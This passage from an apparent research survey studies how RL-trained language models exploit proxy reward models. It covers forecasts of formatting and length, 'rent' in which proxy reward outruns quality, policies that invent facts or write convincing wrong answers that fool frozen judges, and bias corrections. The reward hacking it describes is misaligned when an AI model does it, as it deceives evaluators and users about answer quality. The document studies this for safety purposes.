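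The team retrained the reward model to change how it scored these four attributes. For each attribute, they added about 600 pairs to the original 3,000 training pairs, each made up of a response with the attribute and a copy with the attribute deleted. They also added 600 pairs in which the copy was missing a random sentence, to keep the reward for content stable. Each added pair's label was the probability that the original should beat the edited version. For a placebo reward model, they set these probabilities to match the original reward model's scores. For a treated reward model, they shifted the gap between the two scores before computing the label. If the original reward model scored both versions equally, the placebo's label was 50 percent, and a shift of 4 raw points made it 98 percent.

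All the reward models trained on the same texts in the same order, and only the labels differed. The placebo matters because retraining can change a reward model in unintended ways. When an earlier version of the placebo used more content pairs, responses grew much longer during a 50-step warm-up, and Wang and colleagues went back to the smaller number of pairs.

They built eight treated models, using half of the 16 possible combinations of a higher and a lower sensitivity setting for the four attributes. This let them separate the main effects of the four sensitivity changes. For resource lists, the lower setting left the sensitivity unchanged because the policy already produced hardly any. To check the intended changes, they measured the sensitivities again on the parents' responses. The sensitivities to headers and list markers moved in the intended direction in every treated model, and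 15 of these 16 changes were clearly larger than the accidental changes in other sensitivities. The forecasts used the measured changes.

Each parent first trained for 50 steps against the placebo. Nine 200-step runs then started from that point, one with the placebo and one with each treated model, for a total of 54 runs across the six parents. Before any of these runs, Wang and colleagues sampled 16 responses to each of 200 prompts from every parent, scored them with all the reward models, and fixed both forecasts and the main analyses. During the runs, they tested the policies on 500 other prompts and compared each treated run with the placebo run from the same parent.

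### Forecasts of formatting and length

Two of the eight treated models caused responses to grow until 48 percent of them hit the length limit with one model and 30 percent with the other. Both models rewarded summaries more and headers less. A rule fixed in advance excluded them from the main analysis. With six models left and four attributes, there were 24 possible changes. For 20 of these, the forecast had the same direction for every parent. Between steps 160 and 200, both predictors got the direction right in all 20.

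They differed in how well they predicted the size of the changes. Wang and colleagues measured this with the explained share, which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared forecast errors to the squared changes. A perfect forecast scores 100 percent, and a forecast of no change scores zero. The main comparison covered headers, list markers and length.

| Attribute | Covariance predictor | Price predictor |
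|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 71% | 87% |
| List markers | 91% | 66% |
| Length | 84% | 7% |
| All three | 82% | 50% |

The covariance predictor's advantage comes mostly from length. In two of the six treated models, the price predictor forecast shorter responses, but the policies wrote longer ones. Deletion prices did better for headers, whose price the team could measure directly. A causal measure can thus forecast the effects of training well when the attribute can be deleted without changing much else.

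A variation on the analysis supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues added another term to both predictors: the change in how much deleting a random sentence of content lowers the score. The share explained by the deletion-based predictor rose from 50 to 73 percent, while the covariance predictor's share stayed at 82. Much of what the deletion-based predictor had missed was therefore an unintended change in how the treated models scored content.

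The 82 percent needs some care, because the team fixed the covariances in advance but set the forecast's scale afterwards, by fitting one κ per attribute to the results. The fitted values were similar, at 47 for headers, 41 for list markers and 49 for length, and a single κ for all three also explained 82 percent. Leaving out the two runaway models didn't favor the covariance predictor, which explained 83 percent with them included, while the price predictor explained only 15 percent.

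An unplanned analysis that left out length and included summaries and resource lists gave a different result. With one κ for all four attributes, the price predictor explained 69 percent and the covariance predictor 38 percent. Wang and colleagues attribute this to resource lists, which were so rare that they responded about a tenth as strongly as the other attributes. A forecast for a rare attribute probably needs its own κ.

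The covariance among attributes also failed to predict one small effect. Responses with more headers tended to have more list markers, so raising the reward for either should increase both. Early in training, raising the reward for headers increased list markers by 0.27 standard deviations, but raising the reward for list markers reduced headers by 0.12. This reduction fits the reward model's tendency to reward one less when the other is present. Both effects had faded by step 200.

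### Real upgrades and another algorithm

Implanted changes in how strongly a reward model rewards a feature are artificial, so Wang and colleagues also tested three real changes. They replaced the reward model with a Qwen model trained on 20,000 preference pairs, a Qwen model trained on 80,000, or a Llama model trained on 20,000. They ran each upgrade from three parents and kept the values of κ from the earlier runs, so the forecasts did not depend on the new results. The covariance predictor predicted the right direction in all seven cases where its forecast agreed across parents, and it explained 66 percent of the changes in headers, list markers and length.

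This is the best evidence for the method, since developers would use it this way. It also gives a fairer idea of how accurately the method forecasts size. The largest error was under the Llama upgrade, where the policies added about 3.5 times as many headers as predicted, although the predicted number was small. When the team refitted κ to the upgrade runs, the covariance predictor explained 77 percent and the price predictor 30 percent. The team later added the other three parents, and the forecast explained 74 percent across all six with the old values of κ.

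The original runs used RLOO, an algorithm that subtracts the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt from each response's reward. The team repeated the experiment on three parents with GRPO, which also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. For GRPO, the forecast has to use each reward model's scores divided by their within-prompt standard deviation. It predicted the direction correctly in all 22 cases with a stable forecast and explained 75 percent of the changes, compared with 55 percent for the price predictor.

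### The horizon of the rent forecast

Developers care less about the number of headers than about whether an edit improves the responses. Wang and colleagues measure this with rent, the amount by which a response's standardized proxy reward exceeds its standardized gold reward. Rent is a property of a response, just like its length, so the same formula can forecast it:

change in average rent ≈ κ · (average within-prompt covariance of rent and Δr)

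This forecast doesn't require a list of the attributes that the policy might exploit. Over steps 20 to 30, it ranked the six treated models almost perfectly by their effect on rent, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94 (1 means identical rankings and −1 means opposite ones). By steps 160 to 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the actual ranking was largely the reverse of the forecast. The table gives changes in rent relative to the placebo, in standard deviations.

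| Prices set higher | Forecast (covariance) | Steps 20–30 | Steps 160–200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers, summaries | 0.009 | 0.023 | 0.070 |
| Headers, resource lists | 0.008 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| All four | 0.005 | −0.001 | 0.004 |
| Headers, list markers | 0.001 | −0.006 | 0.160 |
| None | 0.000 | −0.008 | 0.106 |
| List markers, resource lists | −0.009 | −0.029 | 0.232 |

The edit in the last row looked best in the forecast and after 30 steps, but by the end it had increased rent the most. A short trial run would therefore have misled the developers as badly as the forecast did. The forecasts of formatting and length were still accurate at the end, so visible features of a policy's responses can keep changing as predicted after the prediction about quality has failed.

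For all six parents, the correlation was positive early in training and negative late. Under GRPO, it fell from 0.89 to −0.83. However, six edits are few for a correlation, and the early differences between the edits were small.

The ranking still reversed when Wang and colleagues repeated the runs on three parents with the initial spread of reward scores equalized. The forecast ranked the edits perfectly early on, but the late correlation was −0.60. In the original runs, differences in learning speed could have caused the reversal, because the spread of the treated models was up to 1.56 times that of the placebo. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that when a reward model gives the initial policy's responses nearly equal scores, the policy's parameters stay close to their starting values, so under RLOO a wider spread acts like a higher learning rate.

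Most of the late rise in rent came from a fall in gold reward. The score from the original reward model, which no run optimized after the edit, changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The measured attributes didn't explain the rise either. Given how rent varied with formatting, summaries, resource lists and length at the start, the changes in these attributes should have lowered rent by 0.011 on average, but it rose by 0.118, so the policies seem to have lost quality in ways that nobody measured.

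The real upgrades did not show this reversal. The forecast direction was correct for every upgrade and parent, and the three upgrades were in the same order at step 200 as at the start. Under the Qwen model trained on 80,000 pairs, rent had fallen by 0.10 standard deviations after 20 to 30 steps and by 0.38 at the end. A random guess would get the order of three upgrades right one time in six, so the consistent directions are stronger evidence than the order. The directions also held for all 18 combinations when the team added the other three parents.

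Wang and colleagues point out that none of the upgrades made headers less valuable, whereas two of the six implanted edits did. The upgrades also had a larger predicted effect on quality. The highest average covariance between gold reward and Δr was 0.062 for an upgrade and 0.011 for an implanted edit. A forecast of a large improvement should be harder to overturn than a ranking of edits that hardly differ at the start.

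The horizon was also longer for 13 corrections that the same group had tested before, such as length penalties and random audits. The team applied the formula to these when it already knew the results, and the formula ranked their effects on rent with a correlation of 0.91 at step 50 and 0.99 at step 150. It did much worse for gold reward, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.51. These runs started from a policy without earlier reinforcement learning, so step 150 came at a different stage of training.

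No single number of steps therefore works as the horizon for such forecasts. Even without an edit, the sources of rent can change over a longer run. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues found that formatting's share of the added rent rose from −20 percent at step 100 to 35 percent at step 600.

### Larger movements after price cuts

The late rise in rent was greatest for the edits that moved the policy furthest. The edits' ranking by rent correlated with their ranking by extra KL divergence from the starting point, at 0.89 in the original runs and 0.77 in both replications. The two edits that cut the reward for headers moved the policy furthest in all three sets of runs. In the original runs, their effect on headers was close to the forecast early on, but by the end it was 2.7 and 2.1 times the forecast. When the reward for headers rose, the number of headers leveled off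 within about 50 steps, at 0.5 to 0.95 times the forecast.

Wang and colleagues noticed this pattern after seeing the results, so they designed a new test. They built one reward model that increased the reward for headers and list markers and another that decreased it, with equal shifts in the labels and an equal spread of scores. They ran both, along with the placebo, for 400 steps from three parents at three values of β. In all nine comparisons, the policy moved further from its start with the reward model that decreased the reward. But gold reward did not fall as this distance grew, as they had expected it to, so distance alone doesn't explain the loss of quality.

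The excess response to the cut was clear only at the highest β, 0.02, where formatting changed by 1.27 times the forecast after the cut and 0.35 times the forecast after the rise. At β = 0.005, the two changes were about equal relative to their forecasts. At the lowest β, every response from the policy trained on the cut eventually reached the length limit, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

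A changing covariance probably explains part of this. At step 400, the team recomputed the covariance between formatting and the change in reward on the new policies' responses. After the penalty cut, the covariance had doubled at β = 0.02 and changed sign at β = 0.005. The reward models had not changed but the responses had, so the initial covariance no longer described the policy's incentive. Leeper and Zha found that old estimates are safest for modest interventions, and the same seems to apply here, although the size of a penalty change does not reliably predict how far the policy will move.

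### The effect of the KL penalty

The two derivations give different values for κ, and a simple model connects them. Suppose training can only shift the policy along one attribute, by multiplying each response's probability by exp(θf), and an edit raises the reward by p per unit of f. Each step then changes θ by η(p − βθ). The reward pushes θ up, and the KL penalty pushes back harder as θ grows. Starting from zero, after t steps

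θ = (p/β) · (1 − exp(−ηβt))

For small t this is close to ηpt, the result from a single step, and for large t it approaches p/β, the result from the optimum. Under this model, doubling β halves both the final response and the time needed to reach it, but leaves the initial speed unchanged.

Wang and colleagues tested this by raising the reward for headers and list markers at three values of β, with 400 steps per run. They fitted a curve of this form to the total number of formatting elements added per response. The time constant in the table is the number of steps this total takes to cover 63 percent of the distance to its final level.

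| β | Final response | Time constant (steps) | Initial speed (per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |

The initial speed hardly depended on β, as predicted. Raising β fourfold should have cut the final response to a quarter, but it fell only to about half. The policy behaved as if the penalty were β + β₀, with an extra β₀ of about 0.0065. Wang and colleagues suggest that finite step sizes or the algorithm's limits on each update may produce this extra term. In the later test with equal price changes in both directions, the best estimate of β₀ was 0.0029 after the price rise and zero after the cut, so β₀ isn't a fixed property of the training setup.

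A team can predict the direction and relative sizes of the first changes without knowing β. Predicting their absolute size requires a measured κ, because the theoretical value is inaccurate. At β = 0.005, the optimum implies κ = 200, but the fitted values after 200 steps were between 41 and 49. A team can estimate κ from an earlier edit to its own reward model, as Wang and colleagues did for the upgrades.

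### Evidence beyond the small testbed

All of these forecasts are for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy that wrote answers of at most 1,024 tokens. The policy and most of the reward models came from the same base model, and simple rules could find and delete the attributes whose effect on reward was measured. A larger model might generalize more readily from one kind of response to others, and the covariance formula doesn't account for such generalization.

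The *Beam Model Technical Report* offers some evidence from a model with 501 billion parameters. Reflection's team derived a related rule for GRPO, in which the log-odds of a behavior change at a rate proportional to

g · p(1 − p)

Here p is the behavior's current share of responses, which changes during training, and g is how far its rewards exceed those of the alternatives, measured in within-prompt standard deviations. A rare behavior therefore becomes more common only slowly at first, even if its rewards are much higher. At the same g, the log-odds of a behavior found in 1 percent of responses initially rise about 25 times more slowly than those of a behavior found in half.

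The team measured g and the starting value of p before reinforcement learning, fitted the single learning constant on one run, and reused it for the others. For behaviors they wanted to avoid, the rule correctly predicted whether a given reward would increase or suppress them. A companion formula predicted how much each part of the reward would rise. Across 318 runs, its predictions correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler forecast based on the best of several sampled responses. Because these predictions were about rewards rather than attributes, the result supports the general approach more than the accuracy of any forecast about formatting.

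In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on robots. They used a reward model that scores camera images to train a robot policy to open the middle drawer. Before training, successful attempts scored 0.64 on average and attempts that opened the wrong drawer scored 0.61, both far above the overall average of 0.32. The formula implies that both should become more common while attempts that achieved little become rarer. After training, the share of successful attempts had risen by 10.2 percentage points and the share of wrong-drawer attempts by 10.9.

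In another task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. It chose cubes by their position, so stacking the decoy took the place of stacking the red cube. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the scores of the two outcomes with each other rather than with the overall average. They predicted that errors would increase in one of three arrangements of the cubes. In that arrangement, errors rose from 20 to 69 percent of attempts, and in the other two they fell to zero. Their predictions held in all nine of their studies, and in seven of these they made the predictions before training.

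The stacking task exposes the formula's assumption that the probability of each response can change independently. A policy that can't easily produce one behavior without another may not change as the formula predicts, and the forecaster has to know which behaviors compete. Luo and colleagues also found that the highest scores mattered more than the averages under strong optimization. They regard the formula as a first-order description because training can create new behavior.

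Hamidieh and colleagues approximate the policy that a new reward would produce by combining the probabilities of policies already trained on other rewards. This method doesn't depend on small changes, but it does need a set of trained policies. They report that it recovers most of the reward gain from actual training when the new reward is a combination of the old ones. Their main language experiments used a model with 0.6 billion parameters, even smaller than the one in Wang and colleagues' study.

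## Sensitivities measured again after training

A forecast made at the start of a run relies on measurements of the policy's initial responses. To find out whether a sensitivity still holds later, researchers can keep the reward model frozen and apply the same measure to responses collected before and after reinforcement learning. Few have done this. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers and judges, and almost all the error rates it compiled came from a fixed set of outputs. Many more studies report how a policy's behavior changed, but that alone doesn't show that the reward model's sensitivity changed.

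### Implanted prices on old and new responses

Wang and colleagues made such a comparison while checking the eight edited reward models for their forecasting study. They measured each model's deletion prices on responses from before reinforcement learning and on responses from six policies that had trained for 600 steps. The table averages the absolute values of the price changes, each taken relative to the placebo reward model.

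| Attribute | Edited models | Initial responses | Trained policies' responses | Same sign on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headers and bold | 8 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 8 of 8 |
| List markers | 8 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 8 of 8 |
| Closing summary | 8 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 8 of 8 |
| Resource list | 4 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 3 of 4 |

The edits nearly always changed sensitivity in the same direction on the later responses as on the initial ones, but often by a different amount. The changes for headers stayed almost as large, while those for list markers shrank by nearly two thirds. The ranking of the edited models by size of change also shifted. One model's sensitivity to list markers fell by 0.94 on the initial responses, the third-largest change, but by only 0.20 on the later ones, the smallest. Chance differences between training runs can't explain this, because each edited model's changes in sensitivity varied by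 at most 0.04 for headers and 0.03 for list markers across the six trained policies' responses.

Part of the explanation may be that headers and list markers each add less to the original reward model's score when the other is present. The changes for list markers kept 27 percent of their size in the four models that raised the reward for headers, and 48 percent in the four that lowered it. This fits the explanation, but the pattern was found afterwards and in only eight models.

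The way Wang and colleagues made the edits may also have contributed. They built the extra training pairs from responses written before reinforcement learning, so the first set resembled those pairs more closely than the second did. The labels were set to shift the rewards for headers and list markers by 4 raw points, about 1.85 standard deviations, but even on the first set the models learned less than half of that. A sensitivity learned from a few hundred artificial pairs per attribute might generalize less well to new responses than one learned from a large preference dataset.

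The table also doesn't give any reward model's own sensitivity before and after training. It gives differences from the placebo, which leave out any change the two models share. Suppose the placebo's sensitivity to list markers fell from 0.50 to 0.10 while an edited model's fell from 1.38 to 0.42. The difference would fall by 0.56, from 0.88 to 0.32, although the edited model's own sensitivity fell by 0.96.

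The change in reward after a deletion also depends on how much is deleted, since the program removes all of a response's list markers at once. The trained policies' responses had about 15 markers each. If the initial responses had only five, the change per marker would have fallen from 0.18 to 0.02, a much steeper drop than the one in the table.

The six policies were trained against the original reward model, so their responses don't show what a policy trained against an edited model would produce. Wang and colleagues made one measurement on a policy trained against an edited model, using the within-prompt covariance between formatting and the change in reward. The edit increased the reward for headers and list markers. With β at 0.02, the covariance fell by 32 percent over 400 steps on this policy and by 34 percent on a policy trained against the placebo. Most of the decline was therefore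 probably due to changes that further training would have caused anyway.

### The rent study

In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (October 2026), the same group trained a Qwen policy and a Llama policy for 600 steps against frozen reward models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. They ran each of the four pairings with three random seeds. Both reward models learned from the same pool of comparisons, labeled by the gold reward. The Qwen base model learned faster, so the team gave it 3,000 pairs and the Llama base model 20,000, after which both predicted 79.8 percent of held-out comparisons correctly. Differences in what the policies learned are therefore unlikely to come from one reward model being more accurate.

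The gold reward was the average of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Two judges from another model family, Gemma, agreed with it on about 86 percent of test pairs. The team calculated how much of the improvement in proxy reward was rent:

share of gain that is rent = 1 − (gain in gold reward) / (gain in proxy reward)

By step 600, this share was 41 percent for the Qwen policy and 61 percent for the Llama policy with the Qwen-based reward model, and 43 and 66 percent with the other reward model. Wang and colleagues attribute the Llama policy's higher share to its weaker starting point, which left it less real quality to gain. In the first run with the Qwen policy and the Qwen-based reward model, the share rose from 7 percent at step 50 to 39 percent at step 600, while gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat.

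The reward models were frozen, so the share of rent grew because the responses changed. The sensitivity to any one attribute may not have changed.

Judges of the same class can also disagree depending on whether they use a written rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared versions of a medical model from before and after training. Judges with the rubric preferred the later version on 85.8 percent of prompts, while judges without it preferred the earlier version on 78.4 percent. This too is evidence about how the responses changed, not about whether the judges' sensitivities changed.

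### Formatting's contribution to rent

To find out where the rent came from, Wang and colleagues applied their eight rewriting rules one at a time. They calculated each rule's share by dividing the average fall in rent it caused by the total rent added since the start of training. For the Qwen policy trained against the Qwen-based reward model, formatting's share rose from −20 percent at step 100 to 35 percent at step 600. The negative share means that removing formatting increased rent, because the gold reward fell more than the proxy reward did.

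If formatting had kept the same average effect on rent, a policy that used more of it could have increased this share but not changed its sign. The total added rent was already positive at step 50 in the first run, so the denominator doesn't explain the change of sign either. The average effect of removing formatting must therefore have changed. This is good evidence that a sensitivity changed, but the effect is measured on the difference between two rewards, so the proxy's sensitivity to formatting could have risen, the gold reward's could have fallen, or both could have changed.

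The sign also depends on what the rewrite removes. In the later forecasting study, the group deleted formatting from the responses of policies trained the same way for 600 steps. Removing only headers and bold text increased rent by 0.14 standard deviations, and removing only list markers increased it by 0.02, but removing all formatting decreased it by 0.27. Part of the change during training could therefore come from more responses combining several kinds of formatting.

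The pairing of policy and reward model also matters. Formatting accounted for 8 percent of the added rent when the Llama policy was trained against the Qwen-based reward model, and at most 4 percent with the Llama-based one. With the Llama-based reward model, lists of external resources accounted for about 5 percent for both policies. All eight rewriting rules together accounted for only 6 to 30 percent of the added rent, so most of it came from attributes the rules didn't cover, including length.

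The team also tested best-of-n selection, drawing 256 responses per prompt from the initial policies and selecting among them with the same reward models. Formatting carried no rent in the selected responses, and the rules together explained between −29 and 3 percent of the added rent. Selection can only choose among responses the initial policy already gives, whereas training can make rare combinations common and then build on them. Auditors who used best-of-256 to imitate training would have missed the formatting problem.

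The trained policies also ended 112 to 261 nats from the initial policy, whereas best-of-256 selection moves at most about 4.5 nats from it. At 4 nats, training had turned a smaller share of its proxy gain into rent than selection had in three of the four pairings. For the Qwen policy with the Llama-based reward model, the share was −14 percent under training and 28 percent under selection. Gold reward had therefore risen more than proxy reward early in training, and the formatting rent appeared only much later.

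Wang and colleagues also counted responses with formatting in three public series of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The share of these responses rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains a policy on preference comparisons without a separate reward model. This change in behavior is similar to the one in the small testbed, but the counts do not measure a reward model's sensitivity.

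### Invented facts and evasive answers

No deletion rule can remove invented facts, so the team used two sets of questions. One was the set about 300 nonexistent studies, towns and other items, with names made from random syllables. To answer honestly, the model would have to say it couldn't verify the item. A judge recorded whether each response invented specifics, admitted uncertainty or did something else. The other set contained 300 factual questions, first asked neutrally. The table gives the results, with those for the trained policies averaged over three seeds.

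| Policy | Reward model in training | Neutral questions answered correctly | Neutral questions left unanswered | Details invented for nonexistent items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None yet | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen-based | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama-based | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | None yet | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen-based | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama-based | 2% | 98% | 30% |

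Policies trained against the Qwen-based reward model answered nearly every question and made up answers when they lacked the information, while those trained against the Llama-based one mostly explained how to look the answer up. This greatly reduced fabrication, but it also left the Llama policy answering almost no ordinary factual questions. Accuracy on neutral questions fell in all four pairings.

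The table describes only behavior. The evidence about sensitivity comes from comparing the average scores of responses that invented specifics and responses that admitted uncertainty. The Qwen-based reward model scored invention higher by 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations on the two initial policies' answers. The Llama-based reward model showed a difference of 0.00 on the initial Qwen policy's answers. After that policy had trained against it, the same reward model scored invention 0.47 to 0.59 standard deviations lower than admitting uncertainty, depending on the seed.

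The sensitivity changed if we measure it as a difference in mean score. The causal effect of inventing facts on the score may not have changed, because the responses in both groups were also different after training. For example, when a trained policy admits uncertainty, it may also suggest several ways to find the information, which this reward model probably scores highly. Nobody rewrote the same answers with and without the invented facts, so the study can't separate these explanations.

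Such differences can fail to predict the effect of training. On the initial Llama policy's answers, the Llama-based reward model scored invention 0.56 standard deviations above honest uncertainty, yet the rate of invention fell from 95 to 30 percent during training. The comparison left out responses that did neither, such as advice on where to look. It also compared answers to different questions, so it did not measure the within-prompt covariance that predicts early training. The training prompts rarely contained questions without an answer, so the policy probably learned its new behavior on other kinds of prompts and carried it over to these questions.

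With the Qwen-based reward model, the comparison couldn't be repeated after training because nearly every response invented details, leaving almost no honest ones for comparison. Auditors could still measure the effect by writing or generating honest versions of the same answers.

### Why sycophancy did not grow

The team asked the 300 factual questions in three more versions, in which the user suggested a wrong answer, doubted the right one or suggested the right one. Among responses that committed to either the right or the wrong answer, they measured how much the wrong answer's share rose when the user suggested it. It rose by 57 percentage points for the initial Qwen policy and 64 for the initial Llama policy. After training, the increase was between 49 and 67 points, and always within 9 points of the initial policy's figure.

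Sycophantic responses nevertheless had high rent. Responses that followed a wrong suggestion had gold rewards 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations lower than responses that didn't, but nearly the same proxy reward, with differences between −0.21 and 0.18. Their rent was therefore 0.37 to 1.37 higher. Because training optimizes the proxy reward, it apparently gave the policy little incentive to favor either kind of response. Wang and colleagues conclude that policies learn to produce rent that the reward model rewards, while rent that it only fails to detect persists.

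Sycophancy persisted after training, and the proxy remained nearly insensitive to it. The evidence is weakest for the Llama policy trained against the Llama-based reward model, because that policy gave too few committed answers for a precise estimate. The training prompts rarely contained false suggestions, which could have limited any change in sycophancy. That can't be the whole explanation, since fabrication changed dramatically even though its test questions were just as unusual. Sycophancy could well grow with another reward model, as it did on some prompts when Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to select responses.

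### Automatic checkers and judges

Models that check whether answers are correct allow a cleaner before-and-after comparison, because researchers know which answers are right. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) studied a model that scored whether solutions to school math problems put the final answer in the required box. A solution counted as a success only if its final answer was boxed and correct. They measured the model by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random success higher than a random failure, where 0.5 is chance.

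After DPO training of the policy, the checker's AUC had fallen from 0.92 to 0.51. It seemed to have stopped working, but it still separated successes from unboxed failures almost perfectly, at 0.997 before and 0.995 after. What had changed was the mix of failures. If q is the share of failures that are boxed but incorrect, then

AUC = (1 − q) · (AUC against unboxed failures) + q · (AUC against boxed failures)

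The share of failures with boxed answers, q, rose from 0.16 before training to 0.96 afterwards because the policy had learned to box its answers. The checker wasn't meant to judge the mathematics, so it could do no better than chance against boxed failures. Even a perfect format checker would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.52. The overall figure changed only because the mix of failures changed, while the checker's sensitivity to format stayed the same.

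Mistaking such a drop for a fault can lead to retraining that makes the checker worse. In a second test, on electrocardiograms, Cieślak and Łubiński retrained a checker on the new responses, labeled by overall success. In every paired comparison, the checker became worse at detecting the failures it was meant to catch in responses that did not come from the new policy.

Judges can also accept more wrong answers as training proceeds. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies on school math problems in 12 pairings with frozen language-model judges of up to 8 billion parameters. For each pairing, Wang fixed a threshold at which the judge initially accepted 80 percent of correct answers. The judges accepted 16 to 56 percent of wrong answers at the start and 47 to 99 percent by steps 101 to 150. Average accuracy on held-out problems did not rise by more than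 4 percentage points in any pairing. In one typical case, the strongest judge accepted a fluent solution whose only mistake was adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

The judges hadn't changed, but the policies now gave wrong answers that looked more convincing. The fixed threshold may exaggerate how much worse the judges became at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, since scores for correct answers could have risen too. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) found that the best threshold ranged from 0.462 to 1.082 across nine checkpoints, and recommends fitting it to the policy and critic in use.

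A judge's errors don't always grow during training. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a policy for 100 steps on competition math problems with a frozen 26-billion-parameter judge built by their company, FuturixAI. The judge estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Its average estimate stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy. A simpler judge built on the same underlying model stayed 9 to 13 points below.

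The prompts affected the judge's errors more than the training did. In a separate run on problems that the policy usually failed, the company's judge gave answers an average 28 percent probability of being correct, when only 17 percent were. Even there, it accepted 9 to 10 percent of wrong answers throughout the 50 steps. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a much larger judge than Wang did, along with a KL penalty and shorter runs, so the two studies can't show which of these differences kept the errors stable.

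## What happens when a measured bias is removed

Developers who learn that a reward model favors length or headers often try to correct it before they train a policy, usually by estimating how much the score depends on the attribute and subtracting that amount. The estimate comes from an audit distribution, so the correction can go out of date just as the measurement can. Training can also shift the policy from the corrected bias to one the developers weren't watching, a problem Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution.

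### Subtracting a measured reliance

Write φ for the amount of an attribute in a response, and g for the reward model's linear reliance on it, which is the attribute's coefficient in a regression on the audit distribution. The corrected reward is

corrected r(x, y) = r(x, y) − g · φ(x, y)

If auditors repeat the regression on the same responses with the same attributes, the coefficient for the corrected attribute will be exactly zero and the others will be unchanged. This follows from the algebra of regression, even if a weighted sum of attributes describes the reward model badly. The zero coefficient is therefore not evidence that the correction worked.

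In the earlier example of ten responses to one prompt, the centered coefficient for headers was 0.84. Subtracting it gives these scores:

| Kind of response | Number | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, with headers | 4 | 2.2 | 1.36 |
| Long, without headers | 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Short, with headers | 1 | 0.2 | −0.64 |
| Short, without headers | 3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Headers now add 0.36 to a long response's score and subtract 0.64 from a short one's. The two effects cancel in the regression because long responses get 64 percent of the weight. Training upsets this balance by making long responses more common. At β = 0.4, the best policy under the corrected reward produces long responses 98 percent of the time, and the share of responses with headers rises from 50 to 81 percent. A new regression on that policy's responses gives a reliance on headers of 0.35. The correction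 still helped, since the original scores would have raised the share with headers to 97 percent, but it didn't remove the bias from the responses that training produced.

Even if headers added exactly 0.84 to the score of every response, so that the subtraction removed their whole effect, they would still become somewhat more common as responses got longer. To keep headers equally common at the start of training, developers would have to subtract 1.4, the difference in mean score. The reward model would then penalize headers in every response, by 0.2 in long ones and 1.2 in short ones. The right amount to subtract therefore depends on whether developers want to stop headers from affecting the reward or stop the policy from using them more often.

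Reliance can also differ between old and new responses in real systems. DPO uses no separate reward model, but a policy trained with it implies a reward, β · log(π/π₀). According to Lamparth and colleagues, Park and colleagues found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) that this implied reward correlated only weakly with length on the preference data but substantially on the policy's own responses. Adding a length penalty to the training objective made the responses shorter, but length still explained 19 to 37 percent of the variation in the implied reward on the policy's own responses in 11 of 12 settings.

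### Possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing the best policy for the original reward with the best policy for the corrected one, using the same reference policy and β for both. They ask whether true reward, meaning the quality developers want, has gone up or down, and whether the average amount of any other spurious attribute has changed. An attribute is spurious if the average true reward doesn't depend on it once the prompt and the other listed attributes are held fixed.

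| True reward | Other spurious attributes unchanged | Another spurious attribute changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

A length correction would be a contaminated success if it improved answers overall by reducing padding but also made them more sycophantic. Overcorrection can happen because developers subtracted too much, in which case a smaller correction would raise true reward. It can also happen because the attribute carries real information about quality, as length often does, so even a small correction removes something useful.

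The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution. If developers estimate the same correction from two sets of responses, such as one labeled by people and one by a language model, one version may succeed while the other does harm.

The table counts a change in either direction, so a length correction that also made answers less sycophantic would count as a contaminated success, although most developers would welcome both changes. The label "substitution" can therefore include improvements, and readers need to know the sign of the change to tell whether a bias has moved elsewhere.

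### Why a fixed set of responses is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues prove that, in general, no score computed on the audit distribution can distinguish between success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This applies to the reward model's accuracy, its correlation with true reward, its linear reliance on any attribute, and any combination of such statistics, even if auditors know the true reward of every response in the audit.

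The proof uses three attributes, each normally distributed across responses. The reward model adds up all three, but true reward is only the third, so the first two are spurious. In the audit, the attributes are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. The measured reliance on each is 1, and correcting for the first leaves the sum of the other two.

The reference policy's attributes also have means of 0 and variances of 1, but some of them are correlated. For normally distributed attributes and a reward that is a weighted sum of them, the best policy moves the mean of each attribute by its covariance with the reward, divided by β. Dropping the first attribute from the reward therefore has these effects:

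change in second attribute = −(correlation of first and second) / β

change in true reward = −(correlation of first and third) / β

Four reference policies then give four different outcomes. The proof allows any small positive number where the table has 0.1.

| Correlation of first and second | Correlation of first and third | Change in second attribute | Change in true reward | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
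| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5/β | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5/β | +0.5/β | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5/β | −0.1/β | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5/β | Overcorrection |

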